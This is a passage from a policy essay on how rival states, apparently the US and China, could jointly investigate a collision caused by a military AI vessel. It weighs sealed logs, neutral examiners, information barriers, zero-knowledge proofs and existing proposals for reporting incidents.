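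Chinese experts differ on how much to share with the United States. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao warns against rushing into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation, and expects little transparency about strategic weapons in the near term. Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the two countries might eventually share some testing practices and safety information about algorithms, within narrow limits.

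China has also had a bad experience with a joint inspection that cleared it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually let Saudi officials search the cargo at the port of Dammam, with American experts advising them. They found none of the chemicals, and representatives of all three countries signed a report confirming this. The United States still refused to apologise, and many Chinese remember the episode as a humiliation.

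American officials usually ask for more transparency than Chinese ones do, but they guard their own secrets closely. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that could threaten national security, and forbids sending samples from inspections to laboratories abroad. American officials also made hundreds of deletions in the report on Iran Air 655 to protect secrets.

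Other analysts think politics is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements with China and Russia are impossible because both want to overturn the existing order. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder argument that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. For ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, veterans of official US-China talks rated twelve possible AI topics and gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks.

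B could partly test which explanation fits A by asking for information that reveals little about A's sensors, such as the vessel's mode of autonomy in the ten minutes before the collision. If A releases the mode but withholds its camera frames, it is probably protecting its sensors. If A withholds the mode too, the need to protect its sensors doesn't explain the refusal well.

### Showing part of a log

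Engineers and diplomats have several ways to answer questions about a secret record without handing it over, but nobody has publicly tried any of them on a military AI system's log after a clash between rivals.

| Method | What B would get | Where people have tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single records | Parts of a sealed log | Public logs of website certificates | A may leave out the context |
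| Neutral examiner | A report, but no data | Air accident inquiries, reviews of commercial software | The examiner may leak or favour one side |
| Information barrier | A yes or no from a trusted device | Demonstrations on nuclear weapon parts | The sides must agree on the questions beforehand |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a statement about the log is true | Digital currencies, research on AI models | It works only for precisely worded statements |

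Releasing single records is the simplest method, because A can prove that each one belongs to a log it sealed before the collision. But a single record can mislead, since an entry could show that the software detected no obstacle even if an operator had ordered the turn a minute earlier. The vessel could avoid this by sealing each part of an entry separately. A could then reveal the mode and the operator's commands for all 600 seconds before the impact (1,200 small records) and keep every image hidden.

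A neutral examiner could read the whole log and report only the conclusions. Air accident investigators similarly hear the full cockpit recording but publish only the relevant parts of the transcript. Britain tried this approach with software from the Chinese company Huawei, which from 2010 let engineers with British security clearance study its source code at a centre in Banbury. They found serious faults, but for years they couldn't confirm that the code they were reading was the code running in British networks. A registered fingerprint of the vessel's software would solve much of that problem. But Huawei wanted British customers, which gave it a reason to be patient that A's navy would not have.

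An examiner whom both sides trust would be hard to find. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposes the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories as a neutral host for US-China talks on AI. The centre has worked on verification since 1994, but Sandia is an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so China would hardly let it examine a Chinese log. Even a neutral body can lose secrets. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network. A would be wise to make the examiner read the log in a locked room on A's territory and take nothing out.

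Information barriers come from nuclear disarmament. An inspector may want to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal the design. The barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or a red light. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000 on a real plutonium weapon part, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. The owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that the owner hasn't rigged it to show green.

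A similar device could read A's log and report whether the software had labelled B's ship as a ship. But accident investigators, unlike warhead inspectors, often don't know the right question until halfway through the investigation. A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal precise information. If B could keep asking whether the vessel had detected its ship at a given distance, seven answers would be enough to locate any detection range up to 12.8 kilometres to within 100 metres. The two sides would therefore need to cap the number of questions.

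A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that her two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to her, she would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers are strong evidence that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

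With the mathematical version, A could prove that none of the 600 sealed entries contains an operator's order, without revealing any of them. It could also prove that the registered model, given the sealed camera images, labels B's ship as waves. In 2024, a system called zkLLM produced proofs for single runs of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. The model on a patrol vessel could be far smaller, but at ten images a second it would make 6,000 decisions in ten minutes. If each proof took a minute, one computer would need about four days, which is acceptable for an inquiry.

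Like the sealed log itself, these proofs can't show that camera images were staged or that someone gave an order without logging it.

### Proposals for reviewing AI incidents together

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play at unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. In the scenario, one country's weapon hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot because an algorithm had failed. The participants quickly saw that neither country would believe the other's claim of an accident. A former senior US official who took part said a military could prove its case only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. The official also thought neither government would let the other lead an investigation of its forces.

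American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a set of 22 practices for testing and evaluating military AI in December 2024, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). One practice, in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, is for governments to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" involving military AI. These standards might specify which incidents deserve an investigation, whether it should go beyond the country concerned, who may see classified information, and how much to publish. The experts left these questions open and could not bind their governments. Still, Chinese experts helped draft a text that allows for the possibility of an investigation beyond national jurisdiction.

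Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026) proposes a standing body to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and consult on and review incidents afterwards. The body would be modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, with technical officials and industry representatives in its subgroups. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, so naval officers would probably handle the ramming.

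Their post-incident review is the official-level proposal closest to what A and B need. Such a review could consist of two delegations comparing notes, as in the naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Adding sealed logs, an examiner and a written finding on cause to the plan would require much more of both governments.

Elmgren and Koh make a narrower proposal in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026). They want a voluntary channel for technical facts, run by civilian agencies because military contacts break down more quickly. They point out that the existing military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Their channel would exclude attribution and clearly adversarial incidents. They define an AI incident as one that needs an urgent, large-scale response, so a single damaged ship probably wouldn't qualify. Qi makes a similar proposal, in which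 the two sides would quickly exchange the time of an incident, the sector affected, any signs of spoofing, the steps taken to contain it and a first estimate of who was responsible, without trying to settle blame.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* sets more definite thresholds. Governments would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and developers from both countries would review them together. Repairs to a rammed warship could easily exceed $200,000, but the plan is for frontier AI, and A could argue that a patrol boat's image classifier doesn't qualify.

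*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats enforcement, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as separate design choices. Anonymity works well in aviation, where a pilot can admit a mistake without the airline learning who made it, but a system with only two members can't offer that. A voluntary report would be most useful for an incident that the other side hadn't noticed or hadn't understood, since it would already know about a ramming.

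### The ramming, step by step

Suppose A and B had agreed, a year before the collision, on a procedure that combined the proposals above with sealed logs and features of older inquiries. No government has adopted a procedure like this.

| Deadline | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Notice | A reports the collision as unexplained |
| First day | Preservation | Both sides copy their data and exchange fingerprints of the copies |
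| First week | Deposit check | A panel compares A's log with the fingerprints deposited before the collision |
| Sixth week | Limited disclosure | A reveals the agreed records, and an examiner studies the rest |
| Day 60 | Finding and dissent | The panel publishes its view of the cause, with any disagreement attached |

The panel has two members from A, two from B and a chair whom both accept. On the first day, B also seals its radar track and its crew's video. Otherwise, B might trim its evidence after seeing A's. A will also be much more willing to disclose if B has to do the same.

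In the first week, the panel finds that A's log matches the last fingerprint B's ship received by radio, one second before the impact. If the log had not matched, the panel would have reported the mismatch and stopped there, and B would have had good reason to suspect a forgery.

A then reveals the mode and the operator's commands for the last ten minutes, which show that the vessel was steering itself throughout and that nobody sent it an order. The log shows that no one had changed the minimum distance the vessel had to keep from foreign ships in the past year. The chair's technical examiner views the camera images in a locked room at A's naval base and runs them through the registered software 50 times. The software labels B's ship as waves in 46 of the runs.

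On day 60 the panel reports separately on ownership, cause and intent. Nobody disputes that the vessel was A's. The panel puts the chance that the software failed to recognise B's ship at 90%, leaving 10% for false inputs or something the panel missed. On intent, it says only that the log contains no order to ram and that it can't rule out an order given elsewhere.

One of B's members disagrees. She accepts the records but puts the chance of a software failure at 60%, because A's engineers could have known about the fault and deliberately routed the vessel towards B's ships. The rules require her to name the evidence that would change her mind, so she asks for the routes of A's other patrols that month. This is more useful than a flat rejection because A can answer it. The Russian admiral's dissent over the Dogger Bank incident left Britain with nothing to follow up.

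The finding could undo much of the suspicion the collision caused, though it would not make B trust A. In the earlier calculation, the unexplained ramming raised B's estimate that A was hostile from 20% to 43%. Suppose 80% of well-meaning states could obtain such a finding from this procedure, and 30% of hostile ones could too, by luck or careful staging. B's estimate would then fall to 22%, roughly where it stood before the collision.

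### How the procedure could fail

A might go through with the procedure only when the log shows it was not at fault. After ten collisions B would have, say, six reassuring reports and four refusals, and B would be right to discount all six reports. The remedy is to agree in advance which records to open, and to open them after every collision above a certain size, whatever the log contains. A could still break off an inquiry, as Russia did over Syria, but everyone would see it do so.

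Either government could also use the inquiry for propaganda. B might leak a frightening image from the log to the press, or A might quote the 90% and leave out the sentence about intent. Keeping the evidence confidential until day 60 and publishing the finding and the dissent as one document would help a little, but it wouldn't stop a government that cared more about publicity than about future inquiries.

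Officials may resist because they fear admitting fault, which in many countries brings lawsuits and ends careers. Civil aviation separates the cause of a crash from liability for it, and American law keeps the safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Governments can also leave an apology vague. In the letter that ended the 2001 EP-3 standoff, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance. Chinese media reported an apology, while American officials denied that they had accepted blame for the collision. A and B could be equally vague in expressing regret, as long as the technical finding stays precise.

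Sixty days is too long for a crisis that may peak in one night. Dong Ting, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, observes that faked videos often do their damage before anyone has established the truth, and the same is true of collisions. In the meantime, B's captain would have to rely on the hotline and on what A's other vessels visibly did. A could keep vessels with the same software in port until the panel reports, which would protect B's crews and give A a reason to cooperate quickly. But B would then gain by dragging the inquiry out, so the vessels should be free to sail again after day 60 even if the panel hasn't finished.

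The procedure could even make things worse, because it gives A a new request to refuse. Iraq's obstruction looked like a sign of guilt, but was partly driven by fear. As with a missing log, B would hold a refusal against A mainly because the two had agreed to be open, even if A had legitimate reasons for secrecy. A and B can limit the harm by listing beforehand the records that neither will show, such as raw radar data, so that withholding them gives B no reason for suspicion.
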